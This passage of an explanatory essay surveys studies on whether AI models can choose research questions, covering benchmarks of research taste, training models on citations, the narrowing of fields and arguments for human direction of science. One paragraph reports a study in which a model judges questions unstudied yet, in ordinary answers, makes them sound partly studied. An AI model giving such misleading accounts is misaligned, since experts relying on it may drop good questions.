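A record like this for Hsu's paper would show that he asked GPT-5 to extend his 2014 work, that GPT-5 suggested the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach, and that he adopted it. It would also list the models that checked the steps. A reviewer who read this record might have asked why the approach suited the question.

More paperwork could also backfire. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding and vague disclosure rules have reduced transparency without protecting the reliability of research. The life science framework also calls logging every interaction impractical and unnecessary. A short record of the main decisions avoids some of these problems, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better choices. DiscoveryAgent's detailed records helped audit agents catch reporting errors, not poor choices of what to study.

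### What scientists want to keep for themselves

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (Ai2, 2026) reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many were glad to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures, but they were less willing to give up checking the results. Several compared AI answers with the original publications instead of relying on summaries, and they worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

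Ai2 grouped the concerns of the scientists it interviewed under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Accountability means a person has to verify the findings and take responsibility for them. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate the results. The interviewees came from a network built through an earlier survey, so they may care about these issues more than most scientists do. Interviews can show what scientists want to keep, but not whether keeping it improves research.

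Some researchers wanted to protect their own skills. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning techniques they planned to teach future students, and another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from it. Schwartz was relieved to delegate the routine analysis but notes that such work is one of the main ways graduate students learn. Without that practice, students may find it harder to recognise a formula that looks natural but is wrong.

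## Can models choose questions as well as experts?

Taking a research direction from a model, as Hsu did, would be less worrying if models chose questions as well as experts do. That is hard to establish, partly because "research taste" covers three skills. The bee researcher chose a problem when she decided to study winter survival instead of honey yields. She judged proposals when she sorted the agent's forty leads, and she chose an experiment when she decided to move hives next to the ivy. Someone can be good at one and poor at another. Researchers have tested models on all three, but their tests of how well models choose experiments are much better than their tests of how well models choose problems.

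### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test, consists of eight AI research problems. They keep these secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they describe one problem that they left out of the test. It provides about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The task is to select 500 million of them so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts text in all nine languages as well as possible. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score. Someone working on this problem has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, which pages to discard and how to order the rest.

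The model under test only designs experiments and interprets results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on one graphics processor and reports back. The experiments can use up to 40 hours of processor time in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same budget and coding agent, but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

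The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = processor-hours the expert needs to reach a score / processor-hours the model needs to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. A result that takes the expert 40 processor-hours takes the model 40 / 2.3, or about 17. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to 35 hours down to 9. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one than on another.

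The comparison disadvantages the model in one respect, because the model's figure is an average of six runs per problem, while the experts' baseline is their best attempt. Each model run cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of processor time, have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. So the speed at which models reach a good result is improving much faster than the results themselves.

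A high multiplier may reflect optimisation rather than taste, since a model can earn one by adjusting well-known methods efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn provide some support for this. They had a model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, and it classified none as containing a newly invented component. It also found none among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72 percent combined published components, 20 percent tuned an existing recipe and 8 percent modified a component. The lack of invention therefore reflects the problems more than a difference between models and people, since a problem with a clear score and a 40-hour limit may not call for invention.

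The clear score may be a bigger limitation, because most research offers no score at all. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version in which the model couldn't see its score or how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the 0.54 is unfair to the model because the experts in the baseline could still see their scores.

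The strongest experts also used their first experiment to measure how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models mostly didn't do this, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, looked at choices whose results take longer to appear. They searched records of agents' work for points where the agent could go in two directions and one later proved better. They then asked 14 models to choose without seeing what followed. A model got credit only if it chose the better direction with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent.

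The 14 models averaged 62 percent when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21 percent, slightly worse than guessing, when the answer depended on a further check or substantial later work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference. TasteVal's tasks usually take less than ten minutes to score, so success there may not carry over to research where it takes months to learn whether a choice was right.

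### Judging other people's proposals

Tests of this skill mostly measure whether a model agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project at Anthropic, tested this in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on standard tests but fail against new kinds of attack.

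Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them scored each proposal, then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and the researchers revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by how often the two pairs preferred the same proposal.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
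|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a confidence filter together raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent. Their table shows that discussion alone did not raise agreement overall, but only among strongly confident judgements, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Agreement among these rose from 59 to 68 percent, which could be chance, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. The procedure seems mainly to have identified cases on which researchers already agreed, which is still useful for building a test.

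For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

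Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60 percent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from guessing. Some of those models did very well on other kinds of work, so general ability did not guarantee good judgement of proposals.

Part of the gap may be easy to close. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

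A model can also reach the right judgement and report it badly. Judging a research question includes checking whether somebody has already answered it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98 percent of them as unstudied. But in its ordinary answers, it stated this plainly for only 8 percent, and made open questions sound partly studied. An expert who relied on such an answer might drop a good question. Zyskind raised the 8 percent figure to 95 percent by building a fixed answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited.

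### Choosing the problem

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) let models choose the question as well as the method. For their test, SnyderBench, they asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 15 times each, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model first read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. Doctoral students and LLM judges then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

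On design, the graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's papers only 9 percent of the time, but nearly all the models released since January 2026 beat the papers. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create groups that are fair to compare. A very close election is one example, since districts that a party barely won should resemble those it barely lost.

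This is a striking improvement, but the comparison was uneven. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and he had to design studies around data he could get. A proposal only has to look feasible, and Si and colleagues found that model ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out.

Even the recent models mostly lost on the value of the question, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Both findings can be true. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70 percent of pairs, but the pairs where they prefer the model's are unrelated. They will agree on 58 percent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), the rate expected by chance given those preferences, and Snyder will still win 70 percent of the comparisons. So the graders could generally prefer the published questions without agreeing on which individual questions are good. Something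 about how the condensed papers read might be enough to produce that preference.

Hall and Myers wonder whether a good question is a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. They take this idea from the economist Alex Imas. Their experiment is poor evidence for it, because the graders did not know who had written what, unless they could tell from the style.

The pattern looks different in computing, where Zhong and colleagues found that models could identify the directions a research community was working on but rarely its concrete approaches. Their test scored problems by whether other researchers had chosen them, whereas Hall and Myers asked whether the question was important.

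Another approach is to check whether models choose the same research directions as a paper's authors. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* describes a test with 80 pairs of possible next steps for machine learning projects. In each pair, the paper's authors had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Eight models saw each pair in both orders and picked the authors' step both times for between 45 and 67.5 percent of the pairs. In a small trial, ten people who saw each pair in only one order picked the authors' step 61 percent of the time. Counting the models' answers one order at a time too gives them somewhere between 54 and 76 percent. The comparison is rough because the people answered only 23 of the pairs, but it gives no sign that models are worse.

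However, it isn't clear that matching the authors' choices shows taste. In 80 percent of the pairs, the authors' step was closer in wording to the project description than the other step was, so a program that picked the closer text would have beaten every model. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other step. The authors may have been right about those pairs, or they may have preferred the step that suited their own equipment and interests.

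### What "better" can mean when experts disagree

Experts disagree about research ideas in management as well as in political science. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to place research ideas in four quality tiers. Their agreement on the exact tier was barely above chance (0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was 0.307 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The editors thus shared a rough sense of which ideas were stronger but put the boundaries between tiers in different places. Editors who were more senior, felt more confident or knew the topic better were no more accurate.

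The recorded discussions in the AI safety study help explain why experts disagree. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 23 percent they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21 percent they weighted or combined importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

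Careful reading can correct a mistake and an experiment can settle whether a technique works, but no experiment can settle how to weigh importance against feasibility. Even if they agreed on every fact, the bee researcher might prefer the ivy lead because it could help beekeepers within a year, while a colleague might prefer the magnetic field lead because it could change how biologists think about navigation. Which lead is better depends on the purpose, and averaging experts' preferences in a benchmark obscures these differences in purpose.

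Testing the ideas removes some of the uncertainty. In *rTaste*, six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each. The models forecast the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so the study could find good ideas that a model had underrated. Of 415 experiments, LLM judges classified 194 as sound, valuable and new. Forty-four percent appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone, and only 5 percent opened a direction that the paper hinted at.

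The models' rankings added little. A model's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written first. A laboratory that could run only one experiment in five would have no good reason to choose the top-ranked experiment over the one written first.

Running the experiments showed whether they worked, but the judges still had to decide how valuable they were. Each experiment was also limited to 45 minutes on one processor, which rules out most questions that take a field years to answer. Models are improving quickly at experiments with fast feedback and, as measured by SnyderBench, at study design. There is still no sound measure of how well models choose problems, so nobody can say how quickly they are improving at that.

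### Training taste into models

Several groups are nevertheless trying to teach models taste. Training requires thousands of examples labeled for quality, and the source of the labels determines what the model learns to imitate. Bao and colleagues trained their reward model on scientists' ratings, which are expensive to collect, while others use existing records.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They built about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations than the other. Training raised the model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, about level with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6 percent without this training. The trained model was about as accurate on papers published after its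 training data ended.

They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model writes several ideas in response to a paper, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. The reward is the share of comparisons that an idea wins:

reward for idea i = (number of other ideas it beats) / (G − 1)

G is the number of ideas in the group. If the model writes eight ideas and one of them beats five of the other seven, that idea scores 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes the model more likely to write ideas like the highest-scoring ones.

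Three LLM judges preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citation pairs, the figure was 73 percent. Most of the gain over an even 50 percent therefore came from learning to produce ideas that a language model prefers, rather than from the citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained an idea generator in a similar way, with citation labels from more than 100,000 computer science papers. They tried to make the evaluation less circular by comparing the generated ideas with real past ideas for the same research goal.

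A model trained on citations learns to predict what other researchers will cite, which reflects both quality and fashion. The judge trained by Tong and colleagues also got better at predicting which papers would receive more attention online, which is consistent with it having partly learned to recognise popular topics. The researchers acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

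Gong and colleagues reduced each paper to its question and theory, then trained small models to predict which of four tiers of standing its journal belonged to. In management, their best model was right 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 percent, and a majority vote of the editors reached 41.6 percent, excluding ties.

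This result doesn't show that the model judges ideas better than editors do. The model was trained on about 4,500 examples labeled with the right answer, whereas the editors had no such practice. A journal's decision also depends on a paper's methods and results, which nobody in the test could see.

The trained models could be relying on superficial cues that they have learned to associate with each tier. Gong and colleagues argue that they can't be, because untrained models do no better than chance, but untrained models haven't learned those associations. When the researchers shortened the descriptions, one small model fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, which suggests that it had depended on the wording. A larger one fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, so it had probably learned something more general. Gong and colleagues also warn that such models may inherit journals' documented preference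 for incremental work and established theories.

Pan and colleagues trained a model on measured results instead of popularity. A "teacher" model received the direction that had turned out better and wrote reasons for choosing it. A "student" model learned to reproduce that reasoning without being given the outcome. The student then made better choices on unfamiliar tasks and completed more software tasks. The training labels came from tests and measured scores, which makes them more trustworthy than citations, but the method works only where a computer can determine which direction was better.

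These records leave out the questions researchers turned down. Only published work has citations and a journal, and Pan and colleagues could compare two directions only because agents had tried both. A model could learn from such data which of two published papers did better, but to learn whether a field had overlooked a better question, it would need evidence of what would have happened if someone had pursued that question.

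## What happens to a field when many researchers use the same models

A field can overlook a good question even when every expert in it chooses sensibly. The bee researcher knows why she picked the ivy lead, but she doesn't know how many other laboratories got the same suggestion from the same model. If dozens are already planting ivy, she might do better with another lead.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

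*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on whole fields. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A small language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75 percent) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its labels mostly matched those of human experts (F1 score of 0.875).

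Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an average of 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point, much as Bao and colleagues did with hypotheses. In each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position c, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

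knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers. Their extent was also smaller in all six disciplines, and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. Their measurement doesn't establish that, because it compares AI papers with other papers rather than a field before and after AI arrived. The AI papers could be a narrow addition to a field that is otherwise as broad as ever. Shared vocabulary may also explain part of the gap, since two abstracts that mention neural networks look somewhat alike whatever their subjects. The measure depends on a single distant paper in each batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second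 measure, which tracks how evenly papers spread across topics.

Citation patterns suggest that researchers are converging on the same topics without engaging with each other's work. Ten papers that cite the same earlier work could have up to 45 citations among themselves. When the earlier work used AI, the share of possible citations that existed was 22 percent lower than when it did not. Some of the papers that didn't cite each other were very close in subject, which suggests that their authors were duplicating work.

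Most of the AI in this study predates language models. Hao and colleagues count 1980 to 2014 as the era of traditional machine learning, 2015 to 2022 as the era of deep learning, and 2023 as the start of generative AI. Support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data or make predictions from it, were among the most common methods. Such a program can sort images of tumours, but it doesn't propose what to study next. Results since 2023 are similar but preliminary. The study's classifier also misses any use of AI that a paper's title and abstract don't reveal. If an astronomer gets a question from a chatbot and answers it with a telescope, the paper will probably count as one without AI. The study is therefore better evidence about AI as a research instrument than as a source of questions.

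Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The gap in output remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. But their career analysis counts anyone who has ever published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific authors have more chances to do that. If one paper in 100 used AI at random, a scientist with 3 papers would have a 3 percent chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 26 percent for a scientist with 30. AI users would then look more productive even if AI made no difference. The narrowing could also have occurred without AI, because topics with plentiful data might have attracted many researchers anyway.

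### How a hundred sensible choices overlap

Language models could add to the crowding because scientists ask them for research ideas. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Those exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, whereas those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves. Chen and colleagues found that different models working from the same papers tend to produce similar ideas, about half of which are bridges.

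Suppose a field has 1,000 questions worth studying and 100 laboratories, each of which can study one. Every laboratory asks a model for ten suggestions. The lists differ, but the model draws every list at random from the same 40 questions. The laboratories also agree on which of the 40 are most likely to work out.

| How each laboratory chooses | Different questions studied, on average |
|---|---|
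| At random from all 1,000 | 95 |
| At random from its own list of ten | 37 |
| The most probable question on its own list | 12 |

In the last case, about 25 laboratories end up with the same question, and about 70 share just four questions. None has made an obvious mistake, since each chose the most promising question on its list. But if each laboratory has an independent 30 percent chance of answering its question, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the first ten would succeed. The other 15 would add little except replication, which is useful but rarely requires so many laboratories.

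The example exaggerates the problem. Laboratories that read the same papers and attend the same conferences overlap even without AI, so 95 is too high a starting point. Experts also edit the models' suggestions and bring their own data. But Bao and colleagues found that models do share a tendency to suggest probable ideas.

Plentiful data draws scientists to the same topics. A question that an existing dataset can answer might take a month, while one that needs new measurements might take years. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data seemed to influence where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no connection with adoption. They worry about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce. In a preprint of the study, they compared the scientists to climbers who all take the same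 route up the same popular mountain and so never look for a higher one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable, particularly where data are sparse, and those topics would lose researchers if Hao and colleagues are right.

### Which sciences the models learn to help

Models improve more in some sciences than in others. *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) attributes part of this difference to public benchmarks, the sets of test problems that developers use to compare and improve their models. When scientists contribute problems from their field, developers work on them and the next models become more useful in that field. This could attract more researchers, who would then contribute more problems.

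Spelda and Stritecky argue that reviewers who choose problems for a benchmark should check more than whether each problem is valid, because a collection of valid problems can still steer models towards a few sciences. For example, a thousand valid problems about protein structure would do little for someone who studies bees. They want reviewers to consider where a problem will push future models, and they recommend keeping benchmarks diverse by ensuring that a model's score on one is hard to predict from its scores on others. A badly made test would also give unpredictable scores, so reviewers still need to check that the problems are valid. The argument is theoretical, and benchmarks may influence models less than the available training data or what paying customers want.

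### Why moderately good AI could reduce novelty

An economic model suggests that AI could make research less ambitious even without crowding. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, represents questions as points on a line, some with known answers. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so guesses get less certain further from what is known. People who need an answer, such as doctors choosing a dose, act on a guess only if its variance (a measure of uncertainty) is no more than q. A guess with variance v is worth 1 − v/q to them.

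A scientist decides how far beyond the last known answer to go, and how much to spend on improving the chance of success. Going further costs more for the same chance. The reward is the total improvement in other people's decisions. A discovery at distance d improves guesses about everything between it and the last known answer. The average variance in that gap is d/6, so the discovery is worth

d × (1 − d/6q) = d − d²/6q

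which is highest at d = 3q.

Gans then adds an AI that perfectly answers every question between two known points if the points are no further apart than its range, X. It can't help with any other question. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 and 50 milligrams, such an AI might predict its effect at 30 but not at 100. A discovery within the AI's range is worth the full d, because the AI leaves no uncertainty in the gap.

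The table shows what happens when research costs almost nothing and q is 10. Without AI, the scientist would go a distance of 30, for a value of 15.

| AI's range | Best value without AI | Value of matching the AI's range | Distance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 15 | 40 | 40 |

The scientist ignores the weak AI, takes a shorter step to suit the moderate AI, and takes a longer one with the strong AI. The loss of novelty therefore becomes a gain once the AI's range exceeds the distance the scientist would have gone without AI. With realistic costs, that distance is between 2q and 3q.

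Gans also states that scientists shorten their steps only if the cost of research is low enough, but this condition doesn't seem to follow from the model. Suppose the AI's range exactly equals the distance the scientist would have gone without it. The AI then removes the d²/6q penalty at no extra cost, so the scientist gains by using it. With a slightly shorter range, the scientist would still gain, whatever the cost of research. So some range of AI ability should always reduce novelty.

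In the table, a shorter step raises the value of the discovery from 15 to 20, and Gans regards it as an efficiency gain. It is less clear whether that holds for a whole field, because the model has one representative scientist who is rewarded for being useful to others, while real scientists compete for citations and can duplicate each other's work. The model also assumes that AI can't go beyond what is known, which fits mathematics poorly because AI has already solved some open problems there, as Peter Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

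### A growing queue of untested ideas

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

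Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. The scientists also reported their own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding. The survey didn't measure how good the waiting hypotheses were. Codreanu told Annelies Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that many of these hypotheses seemed worth considering.

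The backlog will probably grow more in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up some disciplines more than others, depending on how well they can remove the bottleneck in validation. That bottleneck is much smaller in mathematics than in laboratory biology.

Choosing well matters more when a laboratory has a longer queue of ideas to test. Suppose it has ten ideas, two of them good, and can test eight. If it chooses at random, it will test 1.6 good ideas on average, and with perfect judgement it would test both. A model then adds 90 ideas, three of them good, and the laboratory's capacity rises to ten tests. With perfect judgement, it would now test all five good ideas, but if it chose at random, it would test only 0.5 on average, down from 1.6.

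An expert who keeps 80 percent of the good ideas and 20 percent of the bad ones would narrow the 100 to about 23, of which 4 are good. Testing ten ideas from that shortlist would yield about 1.7 good ones. The laboratory would need an expert this skilled just to do slightly better than it did by picking at random from its original ten.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing hypotheses by their plausibility, their cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. How much a result reduces uncertainty depends on what everyone else is testing. In the example of the 100 laboratories, the most popular question looks excellent on each list, but the twenty-fifth laboratory to study it will reduce very little uncertainty, and that laboratory can't take this into account unless it knows about the other 24.

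### The case for cheap exploration

AI can also broaden a field by reducing the work needed to test ideas that researchers would otherwise shelve. Suppose an idea has a 2 percent chance of producing a result worth 10 units of effort, for an expected value of 0.2 units. It isn't worth testing if the test takes 0.5 units of effort, but it is if the test takes 0.05. The bee researcher set aside the lead about magnetic fields because it would take years to check. An agent might compare her hive records with a public map of the magnetic field in an afternoon and tell her whether a longer study is worth considering.

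*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research adopting AI tended to score higher on measures of novelty and citations, though the results depended heavily on how researchers used it. The most novel work also had high citation impact when scientists adapted AI to their field instead of just importing a tool. This is compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues, because a thousand papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still cover a smaller range of topics than a thousand others. Both studies report only associations, so researchers with more original ideas may simply have been more willing to try AI.

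The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported both effects. According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), more than 60 percent said AI had made research agendas broader and more ambitious, and respondents spent about a fifth of the time they saved on harder problems. But nearly half said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and fewer than 30 percent said it made them more willing to take risks. Gamble's account suggests the answers differ because the questions about breadth and ambition concerned the respondents' fields, where AI helps people find methods from other disciplines, while the question about safety concerned their own projects.

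Easy exploration also depends on existing data. If the bee researcher wanted to know about magnetic fields in a valley that nobody had mapped, she would still have to measure them herself. An idea like that may go untested while the agent works through every question that existing records can answer.

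## Should people keep the choice of questions?

An AI agent that works through whatever questions existing records can answer has in effect set a research agenda. Researchers disagree about whether people should set it instead. Some want experts to choose the questions because they think experts choose better than models. Others would leave the choice with people even if models chose better, so better models won't necessarily end the disagreement. A third group hopes that machines will pursue questions no committee would fund.

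### If experts choose better

The simplest argument for letting experts choose the questions is that models are bad at choosing them. Cohen describes AI's successes so far as what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the solving of puzzles within an accepted framework. In Kuhn's account, new questions arise when people repeatedly run into findings that don't fit the framework. Cohen thinks AI could help by showing scholars odd or neglected material, but he leaves the choice of questions to them.

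The argument that experts should make research choices because they are better at them holds only while they are better. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already used computing time more efficiently than the best expert attempts, and in SnyderBench most recent models beat published papers on study design. If these results hold up in real projects, anyone who defends experts purely on ability should be ready to hand over decisions about computing time and study design. Nobody has a sound way to measure how well models choose problems, so a laboratory can't use this argument to decide when to hand over that choice.

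Even an expert with worse judgement than the model can help as a second filter, if their mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose a model shortlists 80 of 100 good leads and 90 of 900 bad ones. An expert who keeps 70 percent of good leads and 30 percent of bad ones would raise the share of good leads on the shortlist from 47 to 67 percent, but would also reject 24 of the 80 good ones. This is a reason to let experts reject leads, but not a reason to let them choose the question.

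### If science serves people

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, and ask why people should still do research. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains itself. If it gave people a vaccine, they would be right to use it, but nobody could say why the vaccine worked or carry on the research if the oracle disappeared. Somebody would also still have to decide what to ask the oracle.

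They answer that one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding that serves human ends. People understand a claim in this sense if they can explain it, challenge it, and keep the skills to manage without a particular AI system. No one has to understand everything, but each generation has to pass the ability on. They use this aim to derive a two-part test for delegating a task to AI.

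- *Human understanding.* Scientists may delegate the task only if their community can still explain, defend and dispute the results without the AI, and won't lose the skills to do so.
- *Human direction.* Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions decide on goals, priorities and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

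The bee researcher's choice among her forty leads shows how the test works. The agent may generate and rank the leads. The test requires human direction, so if the agent ranks ivy first, she still has to answer for her choice by name, give reasons for it, and be free to refuse ivy. "Ivy flowers when the winter bees develop, and I can test it in one winter" would be an adequate reason, but "the agent ranked it first" would not. Beekeepers and her funder give their views earlier, on whether winter survival should be a priority. The test also requires human understanding, so she has to read the studies that the ivy lead rests on, and her students have to learn to judge leads without the agent before they rely on it.

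Heidari and Mohseni ask for a named person because nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI had ranked first. Naming a person makes the rule enforceable, but also easy to satisfy. The rule establishes who is responsible for a question without ensuring that the question is good. Hsu took his approach from GPT-5, gave reasons for it and defended it in public. He would probably have met the requirement of human direction, but his paper was still flawed.

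A rule like this could lead to deaths if AI working alone would find a cure sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment once trials show that it works, just as they used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it. Scientists would label such a result as verified but not yet understood. In exceptional emergencies, and with democratic approval, researchers could skip the work of understanding their results. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some cost remains, since money spent on explaining results can't be spent on finding new ones.

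Another objection is that an AI might know the public's values better than scientists and funders, who already choose most questions with little public input. Heidari and Mohseni answer that even if a computer could predict an election's winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because voting gives the result its authority. But nobody voted for the scientists and funders either, so the comparison favours giving the choice to patients, farmers and taxpayers over both AI and experts. Heidari and Mohseni accept part of this and want more people involved in setting priorities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly recommends that affected communities take part, particularly when experiments may put them at risk.

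They also leave open whether AI systems might one day help direct science. The systems would need to be able to answer for their claims as scientists do, and the decision would belong to the wider community.

### Four concerns about automating the agenda

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raises four concerns about software that already recommends research questions. Some of these programs predict which topics researchers will connect next, and others, such as Co-Scientist, propose hypotheses. He contrasts them with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures for a goal that people set.

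*Predictions that change what they predict.* A forecast that a bank is in trouble can cause the trouble if customers respond by withdrawing their money. Forecasts of research can also affect their own accuracy. Suppose a program secretly names 20 promising topics, and researchers take up 6 of them. The next year a funder publishes the program's new list of 20, and researchers take up 15. The program's accuracy has risen from 30 to 75 percent, although its topics may be no better. Khosrowi lists five effects such a program could have: speeding up good work that would have happened anyway, starting good work that nobody would otherwise have done, starting worthless work, displacing good work, and preventing worthless work. The program's accuracy doesn't distinguish between these effects, and nobody can observe what researchers would have done without it.

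These programs learn from what researchers published, cited or rated highly. Two topics may be likely to appear together in a paper because the link is promising, or because two well-funded institutes often work together. A program has to learn both patterns to predict well, so its prediction that scientists will study a topic doesn't show that they should. Programs designed to suggest unlikely topics have a similar problem, since a neglected topic isn't necessarily a good one.

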